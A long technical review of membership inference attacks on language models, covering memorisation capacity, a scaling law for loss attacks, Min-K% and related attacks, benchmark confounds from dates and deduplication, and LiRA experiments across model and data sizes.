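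All these figures describe what a model can store after training on the same data many times. Song and Ye found that the number of epochs a model needed to memorise a dataset depended almost entirely on the share of the model's capacity that the dataset would fill. Their fitted curve gives about 15 epochs for 2% of capacity and about 3,100 for 50%. Basareh and colleagues recount a similar result by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. A large language model that sees its data once presumably uses much less of its capacity for individual texts.

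### What happens when the data exceeds capacity

Real text mixes the two kinds of information. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They removed duplicates again after cutting the pages into passages, because 1–2% of the passages were copies of one another.

With little data, the models stored the passages nearly whole. As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation rose until it reached roughly the capacity measured on random strings. It then fell, and the models began to do better on new text. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer store its passages individually, it lowers its loss more by learning what they have in common.

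Limited capacity to store the training data may not fully explain when models generalise. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, which a model can solve by storing the answers or by finding the rule. Some models found the rule straight away, although they had more than enough capacity to store every answer. Which solution a model reached depended on which it could learn faster.

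Limited capacity still restricts how much a model can retain about the average text. If a model stores at most 3.6 bits per parameter and trains on $r$ tokens per parameter, it can memorise at most $3.6/r$ bits per token on average. For a compute-optimal model, with $r = 20$, the limit is 0.18 bits per token, or 0.125 nats. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Its limit is about 0.002 bits per token, or about an eighth of a bit for a 64-token passage.

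Suppose loss varies across passages with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Even if the compute-optimal model used all its capacity to memorize particular passages, the mean losses of members and non-members would differ by only 0.25 standard deviations, giving an AUC of 0.57. In practice, the model also uses capacity to learn the language, so the difference should be smaller.

### The scaling law

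Morris and colleagues ran the plain loss attack on their text models and scored it by F1, a measure that combines precision with the share of members found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{TPR}}{\text{precision} + \text{TPR}}.$$

If half the candidates are members and the attacker labels half of them as members, F1 equals the share of correct guesses, so chance is 0.5. (F1 depends on the threshold more than AUC does. An attacker who simply calls everything a member gets an F1 of 0.67 without looking at the model.)

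For a given model, F1 starts near 1 on a tiny dataset and falls towards 0.5 along an S-shaped curve as the dataset grows. The formula they fitted to this curve, as printed in the 2025 paper, is

$$F_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + c_1\,\sigma\big(c_2\,(\text{capacity}/|D| + c_3)\big)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, $c_1 = 1.34$, $c_2 = -0.034$ and $c_3 = -33.14$.

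The fraction in this formula appears to be upside down. On an infinite dataset, capacity divided by dataset size is zero, and $\sigma(c_2 c_3) = \sigma(1.13) = 0.755$. That gives an F1 of about 1.01, or perfect detection. On a tiny dataset, the fraction is huge, $\sigma$ falls to zero, and F1 is 0.5. Morris and colleagues observed the reverse in both cases, and they give 0.5 as the limit for infinite data. Changing the fraction to $|D|/\text{capacity}$ and keeping the same constants gives an F1 of about 1 for tiny datasets and 0.5 for infinite ones. The mistake seems to be only a misprint, since the predictions they list for particular models closely match the corrected formula.

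The law is easier to use in tokens per parameter. If the slope is matched to the dataset sizes in those predictions, the corrected version is approximately

$$F_1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + 1.34\,\sigma(1.13 - 0.52\,r)\Big).$$

The law's form doesn't depend on whether 3.6 bits per parameter is the right capacity. If every model could store twice as much, the fitted constants would change to compensate. The law would be in doubt only if capacity did not grow in proportion to parameters.

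To test the law on larger models, Morris and colleagues calculated how many passages should produce an F1 of 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55. They then trained GPT-2 models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of those sizes. At 64 tokens per passage, both models have the same three ratios of training tokens to parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | Passages, 124M model | Passages, 1.5B model | Predicted F1 | Observed F1, 124M | Observed F1, 1.5B |
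|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 million | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 6.1 million | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 13.6 million | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The law predicts the attack's performance well at both ends of the curve. In the middle, where the curve is steepest, it overestimates performance by 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, and the attacker labelled half the candidates as members, the three predictions would correspond to AUCs of about 0.99, 0.83 and 0.57.

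At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives an F1 of 0.5001. For Llama 3 8B, which has about 1,900 tokens per parameter, the difference from 0.5 is too small to be meaningful. Both figures extrapolate beyond the largest ratio in the table, but detection had nearly vanished at a ratio of 7, and there is no obvious reason for a plain loss attack to work better at higher ratios.

### More parameters, more data, or both

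With the amount of data fixed, adding parameters lowers the number of tokens per parameter and helps the attacker. For 10 billion training tokens, the law gives these scores:

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.7 | 0.56 |
| 3 billion | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 0.93 |

If a developer increases parameters and training data in proportion, the ratio stays the same and so does the predicted F1. The two GPT-2 models nearly test this, because the larger has about 12.6 times as many parameters and trained on 12.6 times as many passages. From the smaller model to the larger, the observed F1 fell by 2 points at 0.8 tokens per parameter and rose by 5 points at 3.2 and by 1 point at 7. These figures don't suggest that size alone protects training data. They also don't fit very well with the square-root growth of information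 that Finzi and colleagues estimated for Pythia, under which a larger compute-optimal model should retain less information per token. But two model sizes are limited evidence, and Finzi and colleagues were bounding information, whereas F1 measures what one attack can detect.

The effect of model size is visible only on the sloping part of the curve, between roughly 1 and 7 tokens per parameter. Doubling the parameters of Llama 3 8B without changing its training data would take it from about 1,900 tokens per parameter to about 950, and the law would give an F1 of 0.50 for both models. An experimenter comparing heavily trained models with a loss attack could easily conclude that size doesn't matter, when the attack is too weak to detect the difference.

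*CheckMIABench* (2026) tested attacks on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same documents. The non-members were the documents that came next in the training order. No attack had an AUC significantly above 0.5 at any size. The models appear to be from the Pythia family, which would put them at about 2,900 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 70 for the largest. The law predicts that attacks do no better than chance on all of these models, so the results are consistent with it but are only a weak test of it.

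*OLMo-Detect* (2026) ran attacks on OLMo 2, another family of open language models, and its results only partly fit the law. The average AUC of attacks that need no labelled examples rose from 0.56 for the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.58 at 7 billion, 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The law predicts this rise, because larger models in this family have fewer training tokens per parameter. But it also predicts chance-level AUC for all four models, since even the largest has almost 200 tokens per parameter. The choice of texts may explain part of the excess. The averages include material from later training stages, and some small sets of mathematics problems from those stages were far easier to detect than ordinary pretraining text.

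### Where the law stops

The law describes only the plain loss attack. At 20 tokens per parameter, where the law predicts chance performance, Hayes and colleagues reached AUCs of 0.55 to 0.70 with LiRA. Banaei and colleagues found a similar gap between attacks at a far higher ratio, in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Attacks without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance, while using an exact reference model raised the AUC to 0.767. An F1 of 0.50 on the law's curve therefore doesn't mean that the training data is undetectable.

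It also describes the average passage. Many of the texts that Morris and colleagues' models memorised most contained rare words, often from languages that hardly appeared elsewhere in the data. A few such texts would barely change the overall F1, just as they would barely change AUC.

Removing duplicates also matters, because a passage that occurs 100 times in the data has 100 chances to be stored, and the number of tokens per parameter doesn't account for this repetition. More data does seem to weaken the trace of repeated passages too. In experiments on the Hubble models, the same planted texts left a weaker trace when the training set was larger.

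The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so one unexpected name can noticeably shift a passage's average loss. In a document of several thousand tokens, these variations partly cancel out, though differences in subject and style remain. The law has no term for length, and it's hard to say how far the curve would move for whole articles or books. The law is based on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, so applying it to one with hundreds of billions assumes that the ratio of data to parameters still affects detection in the same way.

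## What do standard attacks find on open language models of different sizes?

According to the scaling law of Morris and colleagues, a plain loss attack should do little better than guessing on most released language models, because these usually train on far more than seven tokens per parameter. Even so, researchers who ran early tests on such models reported that attacks clearly succeeded and worked better on larger models.

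### WikiMIA and attacks that need no reference model

Developers rarely publish their training data, so *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) uses dates to infer what a model trained on. Its benchmark, WikiMIA, treats 394 event pages that were on Wikipedia before 2017 as members, because many language models train on Wikipedia. The non-members are 394 event pages created after 1 January 2023, too late for any model released before then to have trained on them. Shi and colleagues cut the pages to between 32 and 256 tokens and also tested paraphrases written by ChatGPT.

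They introduced an attack called Min-K%, which looks only at the least likely tokens in a text. If $M$ is the set containing the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Min-K% is based on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and that training on the text would have raised them. Suppose two ten-token texts both have an average loss of 2. In the first, every token has a loss of 2, while in the second, eight tokens have a loss of 1 and two have a loss of 6. The loss attack gives both texts the same score. With $k = 20$, the value Shi and colleagues used, Min-K% gives the first text a score of −2 and the second −6, so the first looks more like a member.

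On WikiMIA, Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the loss attack. Shi and colleagues also attacked LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters, and the AUC rose with size. They thought this was probably because larger models memorise more.

Two older attacks also need no reference model. The zlib attack divides the loss by the length of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program. A low loss is then stronger evidence of membership if the text is hard to compress. The neighbourhood attack uses a second language model to make near-copies of the text with a few words replaced, then subtracts their average loss from the loss on the original. If the model under attack trained on the exact wording, the original should have a noticeably lower loss than the near-copies.

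Min-K% has a weakness that *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out: it tends to mistake unseen text for training data if the text consists of common words. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, tried to correct Min-K% by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same position. In the notation of *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), the score for one token is

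$$\frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before the token, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the next token comes from the model's own predictions. The attack then averages the lowest $k$% of these scores.

Suppose the token in the text had a probability of 10%. If the model gave the other 90% to a single alternative, the score is −3. If it gave 20% to one alternative and 10% to each of seven others, the score is only −0.5. An unlikely token therefore counts strongly against membership only when the model confidently predicted something else. The calculation needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which providers of closed models often don't share.

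Zhang and colleagues reported that Min-K%++ beat the next-best attack on WikiMIA by 6 to 10 percentage points of AUC. On MIMIR, a harder benchmark, it only matched an attack that uses a reference model.

### Pythia from 70 million to 12 billion parameters

MIMIR comes from Duan and colleagues, who tested five attacks on models with public training data. They mainly used Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. The data was a deduplicated version of the Pile, a collection of English text from many sources. They attacked the models after about one epoch, or roughly 207 billion tokens, which is about 3,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 17 for the largest.

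Duan and colleagues took members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, using 1,000 of each for every source and 10,000 of each for the Pile as a whole. They cut every text to at most 200 words. The table gives the AUCs for the loss attack and for a reference attack that subtracts the loss of StableLM, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

| Source | Loss, 70M | Loss, 12B | Reference, 70M | Reference, 12B |
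|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.503 | 0.516 | 0.504 | 0.579 |
| Web pages | 0.494 | 0.516 | 0.489 | 0.582 |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.516 | 0.559 |
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 0.506 | 0.527 | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| Hacker News (discussions) | 0.494 | 0.518 | 0.495 | 0.565 |
| DM Mathematics (exercises) | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.520 | 0.512 |
| GitHub (code) | 0.629 | 0.678 | 0.584 | 0.559 |
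| Whole Pile | 0.503 | 0.513 | 0.511 | 0.558 |

No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub, whatever the model, but the scores mostly rise with model size. The reference attack's rise on the whole Pile is too large to be sampling error, since an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.004 with 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. On the mathematics exercises, however, neither attack's AUC rises with size.

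Duan and colleagues tried eight reference models and chose StableLM because it worked best. With all eight, the AUC on Wikipedia was higher for the 12-billion-parameter model than for the 160-million-parameter model, but the size of the increase depended on the reference model. With the seven other than StableLM, the AUC for the largest model was between 0.510 and 0.546. Some of the increase may also come from better calibration. If StableLM's losses resemble those of a large Pythia model more than those of a small one, the larger model's scores would be less noisy even if it had memorised no more.

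They found a similar rise in GPT-Neo, an older family trained on the same collection. The reference attack's AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.511 at 125 million parameters to 0.545 at 2.7 billion. In OLMo, a family trained on far more text, they found no consistent difference between the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. The smaller model had about 3,000 training tokens per parameter and the larger had about 360, so both are in the range where Morris and colleagues' law predicts no visible effect of size.

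### Why the scores are so low

Duan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the amount of training data, the small number of epochs, and the text that members and non-members have in common. They tested the first explanation with checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developers save during training. At each checkpoint, they took members from the most recent 100 training steps and used the same non-members. The AUC started near chance, rose quickly over the first few thousand steps, and then gradually declined as the models processed more data. They tested the second explanation on models that had each processed 55 billion tokens but had repeated smaller datasets up to 14 times. The AUC rose roughly in proportion to the number of epochs.

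One measure of common text is the share of a non-member's seven-word sequences that also occur somewhere in the training data. This share averaged 32.5% for Wikipedia, 41.0% for PubMed Central and 76.9% for GitHub. Most of these repetitions are quotations, stock phrases and boilerplate, which remain even after developers remove duplicate documents. Training lowers the loss on repeated phrases wherever they occur, including in non-members, so the difference in loss between members and non-members shrinks.

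Overlap also makes it less clear what an auditor should count as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in members with similar words, which leaves most of the private information intact. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, the loss attack flagged only about 2.5% of these altered members. Not flagging them is correct by the usual definition, since the model never trained on the altered text, but someone worried about a leaked medical note would want to know about near-copies too.

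### How dates produced false successes

The high scores on WikiMIA can be explained by differences in dates and wording between members and non-members, rather than by memorisation. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested ways to separate the two groups without a language model. One method extracted the dates mentioned in each text and classified the text as a member if they were all before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, it found 52.3% of the members, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++, the best previously published attack. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, found 94.7%.

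Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs Are Rushing Nowhere*, got an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA with a similar classifier. The most useful words for the classifier were years, such as 2014 and 2023. They tested it on eight versions of six datasets whose creators had collected non-members after the model's release, and it beat chance on every one.

Researchers had tried to avoid such differences, with little success. In one set of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, both members and non-members were first published between 1850 and 1910. But the library had changed its standard preface over the years, for example by replacing ".htm" with ".html" at the end of a web link. Using details like this, Das and colleagues identified 55.1% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 18.8% for the best attack that used the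 model. In another dataset, one group of scientific papers came from February 2023 and the other from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the term "GPT-4" or a marker for a conference with a deadline that month.

BookMIA, a dataset Shi and colleagues used to test GPT-3, has the same problem. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88 on it, and Shi and colleagues then flagged more than half of the excerpts from nearly 90 of 100 copyrighted books as likely training data. Das and colleagues got an AUC of 0.91 on BookMIA without querying GPT-3. GPT-3 may well have been trained on those copyrighted books, but the Min-K% results are poor evidence of that, because old books can be separated from new ones equally well without the model.

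A blind classifier learns from labelled examples from the benchmark, which the attacks on the model usually don't, so its better score doesn't prove that those attacks also responded to dates. Duan and colleagues found stronger evidence that the attacks respond to dates by keeping their Wikipedia members and replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The table shows the AUC of the reference attack before and after the change.

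| Non-members | 160M | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same period as members | 0.515 | 0.544 | 0.565 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| From August 2023 onwards | 0.602 | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.788 | 0.796 |

On the largest model, thresholds that flagged 1% of the recent articles flagged between 7.5% and 10.3% of the non-members from the same period as the members. Much of what the attacks had detected was therefore the age of the text.

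Using recent non-members also made the effect of model size look about three times as large. From the smallest model in the table to the largest, the AUC rises by 0.06 with the original non-members and by 0.19 with the recent ones. A plausible reason is that larger models learn more about the world up to the end of their training data, so they predict older articles better, while later events remain hard to predict. Shi and colleagues also split their texts by date, so the trend they found in LLaMA isn't good evidence that larger models memorise more of their training texts.

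The paraphrases in WikiMIA support this reading. If Min-K% detected memorised wording, it should do much worse on texts that ChatGPT has reworded, but its AUC on Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters was 0.67 for the original texts and 0.66 for the paraphrases. On LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, it was 0.74 for both.

Researchers still use WikiMIA to test new attacks. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026) reports results on both WikiMIA and MIMIR. The ranking of the older attacks is unstable. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), the plain loss attack has an average AUC of 0.622 on 32-token texts across five models with 2.7 to 20 billion parameters. Min-K% scores 0.623, and Min-K%++, which was meant to improve on Min-K%, scores 0.594.

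### How removing duplicates can create a difference

The Pile's own training and test sets avoid the problem with dates because its creators split the collection at random. Meeus and colleagues confirmed this by testing a bag-of-words classifier on texts from both sets. It scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on six of seven sources and 0.55 on web pages.

But Duan and colleagues had also reduced overlap by removing every non-member that shared more than 80% of its 13-word sequences with the training data. They did not filter the members for overlap with other members, so the two groups no longer came from the same population.

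*CheckMIABench* gives an example of the problem. Suppose a collection contains two copies of a rare document. If both land in the training set and the developer removes duplicates there, one copy remains. If both land in the test set and the developer compares test documents only with training documents, both remain. To avoid this difference, the developer would have to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which nobody can do after a model has been trained.

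The effect is large in code. Most GitHub files contain licence notices and other standard passages, so the non-members that pass the filter are unusual files. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.68 on GitHub files, about the same as the attacks on the 12-billion-parameter model. This probably explains the high GitHub scores in Duan and colleagues' results, as they suspected. On the other sources, the classifier stayed close to chance.

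To test their explanation about overlap, Duan and colleagues also applied a stricter filter, keeping only non-members with at most 20% of their seven-word sequences in the training data. On PubMed Central, the AUC of Min-K% rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But Meeus and colleagues' classifier reached 0.783 on the same source without using the model, so the rise isn't strong evidence that overlap had been hiding the members. On Wikipedia, the loss attack's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666, while the classifier reached only 0.580. The filter may have revealed some membership signal there, though a better blind classifier might have closed that gap too. Duan and colleagues warned other researchers not to use this filter to build benchmarks.

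### Clean splits from checkpoints

*CheckMIABench* avoids these problems by using the order of the training data. Pythia's developers removed duplicates, cut the text into pieces of equal length, and shuffled the pieces before training. The pieces a model processed before a given checkpoint therefore come from the same population as those it processed afterward.

The benchmark uses the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first epoch. Its members come from all the steps before that checkpoint, and its non-members come from the next 1,500. Four kinds of blind classifier found no difference between the groups, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. The benchmark covers six attacks, including MoPe, which measures how the loss responds to small random changes in the model's parameters, and ReCaLL, which measures how it responds to an extra passage placed before the text.

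| Attack | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.506 |
| Min-K% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.489 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.496 | 0.499 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.489 |
| zlib | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| MoPe | 0.487 | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.495 | 0.493 |
| ReCaLL | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.493 | 0.487 | 0.498 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 0.013, so none is significantly above 0.5, and no attack improves with model size. On OLMo with 7 billion parameters, ReCaLL had the highest AUC, 0.521, which is also consistent with chance.

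Meeus and colleagues got similar results in an earlier test. They ran five attacks from 2024 on Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, using the milder version of MIMIR without its GitHub files. All five attacks were claimed to outperform older ones, but none did significantly better than guessing.

These results don't rule out the small rise that Duan and colleagues found. Their loss attack's score rose by only about 0.01 on the whole Pile between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members can't reliably detect a change that small. *CheckMIABench* also leaves out the two largest Pythia models and the reference-model attack, which showed the clearest rise. Running that attack on these cleaner splits, with all the Pythia sizes and perhaps ten times as many texts, would test the trend better.

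### A trace that grows with size

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of training more directly in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. They also used Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile, but they estimated the average membership gap rather than classifying individual texts. This gap is how much training on a batch of texts improved the model's predictions of that batch on average.

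Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. It compares how much the loss fell on the batch, from just before the model trained on it to some later checkpoint, with how much it fell on held-out texts over the same period:

$$\text{effect} = \big(L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}\big)_{\text{batch}} - \big(L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}\big)_{\text{held out}}.$$

Suppose that the average loss on the batch falls from 2.60 to 2.45, while the loss on the held-out texts falls from 2.70 to 2.57. The falls are 0.15 and 0.13, so training on the batch accounts for 0.02. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give a difference of 0.12, but 0.10 of that existed before the model had trained on the batch.

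The method therefore works even if the held-out texts are harder or easier than the training texts. It assumes only that average loss would have fallen equally on both groups if the model had trained on neither. This is useful with Pythia, because its developers removed duplicates from the training set but not from the held-out set.

Lesci and colleagues followed about 100 training sequences from every 1,000 steps, along with 2,000 held-out sequences, through the checkpoints of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Every batch left some trace immediately after the model trained on it. In the smallest model, no significant trace remained at later checkpoints. In larger models, the trace was stronger and lasted longer, though it still faded before levelling off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first epoch, the effect of many batches was no longer significant, and the most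 recent batches had left the strongest traces. Duan and colleagues' attacks were also slightly better at detecting recent members.

The immediate trace also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Pythia's developers lowered it gradually over most of the training run, and the immediate trace shrank too. In Duan and colleagues' checkpoint experiment, the AUC declined as the models processed more data. The falling learning rate could explain part of that decline, because the members always came from the latest 100 steps.

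All the Pythia models trained on the same data, so these results are stronger evidence than the attack scores are that larger models retain more of each text. They are also compatible with the results of *CheckMIABench*, because a real difference in averages can be too small to identify single texts. Suppose that training on a text lowers a small model's final loss on it by 0.01 and a large model's by 0.02, while losses vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5. The loss attack would then have AUCs of 0.506 and 0.511, both indistinguishable from chance in a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members.

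Lesci and colleagues could detect such differences because they measured the loss on each text before and after training, which largely cancelled out the text's difficulty. If the change in loss has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across texts, its average over 100 texts has a standard error of 0.005. The small model's trace would then be two standard errors from zero and the large model's four. An attacker who has only the finished model can't compare losses before and after training. A reference model removes some of the variation in difficulty, which may be why the reference attack showed a clearer rise with size than the loss attack did.

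## What do the strongest attacks find when size and data are varied separately?

The attacks that barely beat chance on Pythia used either no reference model or one that other developers had trained on different data. They may have missed most of the available evidence, or large language models may leave little to find. According to *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, by the research group SAFR AI, the poor results led Duan and colleagues to speculate about the second possibility.

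An attack that uses as much of the available evidence as possible can help separate the two explanations. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA on models with 10 million to 1,018 million parameters in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the retitled final version of their paper. They trained more than 4,000 models, which let them vary model size and data size separately.

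### How they set up the attack

Hayes and colleagues trained all their models, which follow the design of GPT-2, on texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each experiment, they drew a pool of texts and trained each model on a random half of it. Members and non-members therefore come from the same population, so neither dates nor one-sided deduplication can reveal which texts were members. The largest pool held about 100 million texts, whereas earlier studies with strong attacks had trained models on fewer than 100,000.

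This setup is close to ideal for an attacker. The reference models share the target's design, training recipe and data source, and the researchers know exactly which texts are members.

To choose the number of reference models, they attacked a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 7 million texts. The relative gains they report imply an AUC of about 0.56 with one "in" and one "out" model, and about 0.63 with eight of each. With 64 of each, the AUC was 0.678. Going from 128 of each to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so they used 128 reference models in total for most experiments.

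They also tried RMIA, an attack designed to need fewer reference models. It divides the target's score on a text by the average score from the reference models, then checks how often this ratio exceeds the same ratio for other texts. With four "in" models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had the higher AUC, at 0.678 compared with 0.658 for RMIA. An attacker who can train only a few reference models might therefore do better with RMIA, but LiRA gives a better idea of how much membership can be detected.

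### Fixed data and growing data

In both experiments, each model trained for one epoch on texts averaging about 400 tokens. One experiment used $2^{23}$ texts, or about 8.4 million, for every model size. The other used a compute-optimal amount of data for each model, 20 tokens per parameter.

With the data fixed, attack success rose with model size. Hayes and colleagues repeated this attack 16 times for each size with different random seeds, and the average TPR increased from each size to the next at the false-positive rates they plotted. When the data grew with the model, success did not rise steadily with size. The table gives the AUCs for these compute-optimal models. Its last column shows how many tokens per parameter a model of each size would get from the fixed dataset.

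| Parameters | Compute-optimal texts | Compute-optimal AUC | Tokens per parameter on the fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.5 million | 0.592 | 336 |
| 44M | 2.2 million | 0.620 | 76 |
| 85M | 4.3 million | 0.699 | 39 |
| 140M | 7 million | 0.678 | 24 |
| 302M | 15.1 million | 0.689 | 11 |
| 489M | 24 million | 0.547 | 6.9 |
| 604M | 30 million | 0.654 | 5.6 |
| 1,018M | 51 million | 0.553 | 3.3 |

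The overall range of 0.55 to 0.70 is the same as in the paper's first version. The figure for the 140M model varies slightly within the final version, which also gives 0.683 and 0.675 for what seems to be the same configuration.

Hayes and colleagues got more precise figures from a smaller comparison with fixed data. They trained 125 copies of the 140M model and 127 of the 302M model on the same set of about 524,000 texts, changing only the order, then attacked every copy and averaged the results.

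| | 140M | 302M |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.706 | 0.752 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 10.4% | 18.1% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 3.0% | 7.3% |

Across copies, the AUC's standard deviation was 0.004 for the smaller model and 0.007 for the larger, so the difference between the models is far larger than chance variation in training. The difference is most pronounced at low false-positive rates. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.752 would correspond to a TPR of about 9% at 1% FPR and 2% at 0.1% FPR. The measured rates are two and four times as high, respectively, so a minority of texts must leave much stronger traces than the rest.

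It is less clear what changes in the larger models. For three texts, Hayes and colleagues plotted the losses of the "in" and "out" models at each size, with all models trained on the 8.4 million texts. Losses fell as the models grew, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed. The rise in attack success may come from other texts, or losses may vary less among large models, which would make the same gap easier to detect.

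### Is there a trend in the compute-optimal results?

In the compute-optimal experiment, the AUC rose as models grew to 85 million parameters, stayed near 0.69 up to 302 million, then fell to 0.547, recovered to 0.654 and fell again. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly flat lines, since data and parameters grew together. The scaling law for loss attacks also implies this, because it depends only on the ratio of data to parameters.

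These eight points don't establish a trend in either direction. The rank correlation between size and AUC is −0.26, and a correlation at least that strong would occur about half the time if the order were random. The three largest models all have lower AUCs than the three before them, which might suggest that detection gets harder beyond some size. But that grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and the 604M model was much easier to attack than the smaller 489M model.

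The jumps are too large to be ordinary variation between training runs. The three figures for the 140M model differ by less than 0.01, while the AUC drops by 0.14 between 302 and 489 million parameters. The TPR did vary more between runs for larger models in the fixed-data experiment, especially at low false-positive rates, where the attack on one target failed badly. But that experiment showed no dip at any size, so the drop probably has more to do with how the compute-optimal models trained than with their size.

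Hayes and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, slight differences between training runs can turn correct decisions into wrong ones, which matters a lot when an attack identifies very few members. This could explain erratic TPRs at very low false-positive rates, but not such a large fall in AUC, which takes all thresholds into account. Second, Chinchilla is only one of several scaling laws, and using a different one to choose the amount of data might give steadier results. But that would change the ratio of data to parameters, and it isn't obvious why a constant ratio should produce jumps.

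The learning rate may be a better candidate. When they trained the 140M model for ten epochs, its AUC after the first epoch was 0.573, compared with 0.678 for the model trained for one epoch. They attribute this gap to variation between runs and to very different learning rates. By the end of the first epoch, the learning rate has reached its minimum in a one-epoch run but is still near its peak in a ten-epoch run. Training settings can therefore move the AUC by 0.1 with size and data unchanged, which is two-thirds of the range in the table. Other changes had less effect. Making the learning rate decline linearly, instead of on the usual curve, gave 0.676, and removing two other standard features of training gave 0.660 and 0.673.

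Repeating the compute-optimal experiment with settings tuned separately for each model size would show whether the dip at 489 million parameters is real. For now, the results show only that, at 20 tokens per parameter, LiRA did better than chance on every model tested, with an AUC no higher than 0.7.

### Changing the data and the number of epochs

With the model fixed at 140 million parameters, detection was easiest with a medium-sized training set. Hayes and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on sets of 50,000 to 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large sets.

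The fall at the large end is expected from the other evidence. At the small end, the model may not have trained for long enough. Its run on 7 million texts took roughly 60,000 steps, or a little under 120 texts per step. At that rate, 50,000 texts last about 430 steps. These experiments usually raise the learning rate gradually over the first 750 steps, so training would have ended before the learning rate reached its peak. A model trained so briefly would still be close to its random starting point and couldn't have memorised much about any text.

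A second epoch raises the attack's AUC substantially even if the total amount of training stays the same. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44M model for one epoch on a compute-optimal set and another for two epochs on half of that set. The attack's AUC was 0.620 on the first model. On the second, it was 0.628 after one epoch and 0.744 after two.

The 140M model reached an AUC of 0.797 after ten epochs on 7 million texts. On about 524,000 texts, detection improved much faster:

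| Epochs on about 524,000 texts | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.944 |
| 13 or more | about 1.00 |

Texts in the small set were thus easier to detect after two exposures each than texts in the large set were after ten. Detectability depends on how much other text the same parameters have to fit, as well as on the number of exposures.

These figures also help explain why the scaling law doesn't match the one-epoch results. At 524,000 texts, the 140M model has only 1.5 tokens per parameter, and the law predicts an F1 of about 0.89 for a plain loss attack. After one epoch, even LiRA falls well short of that. The law probably describes models trained on their data many times, and it fits the results after two or three epochs much better.

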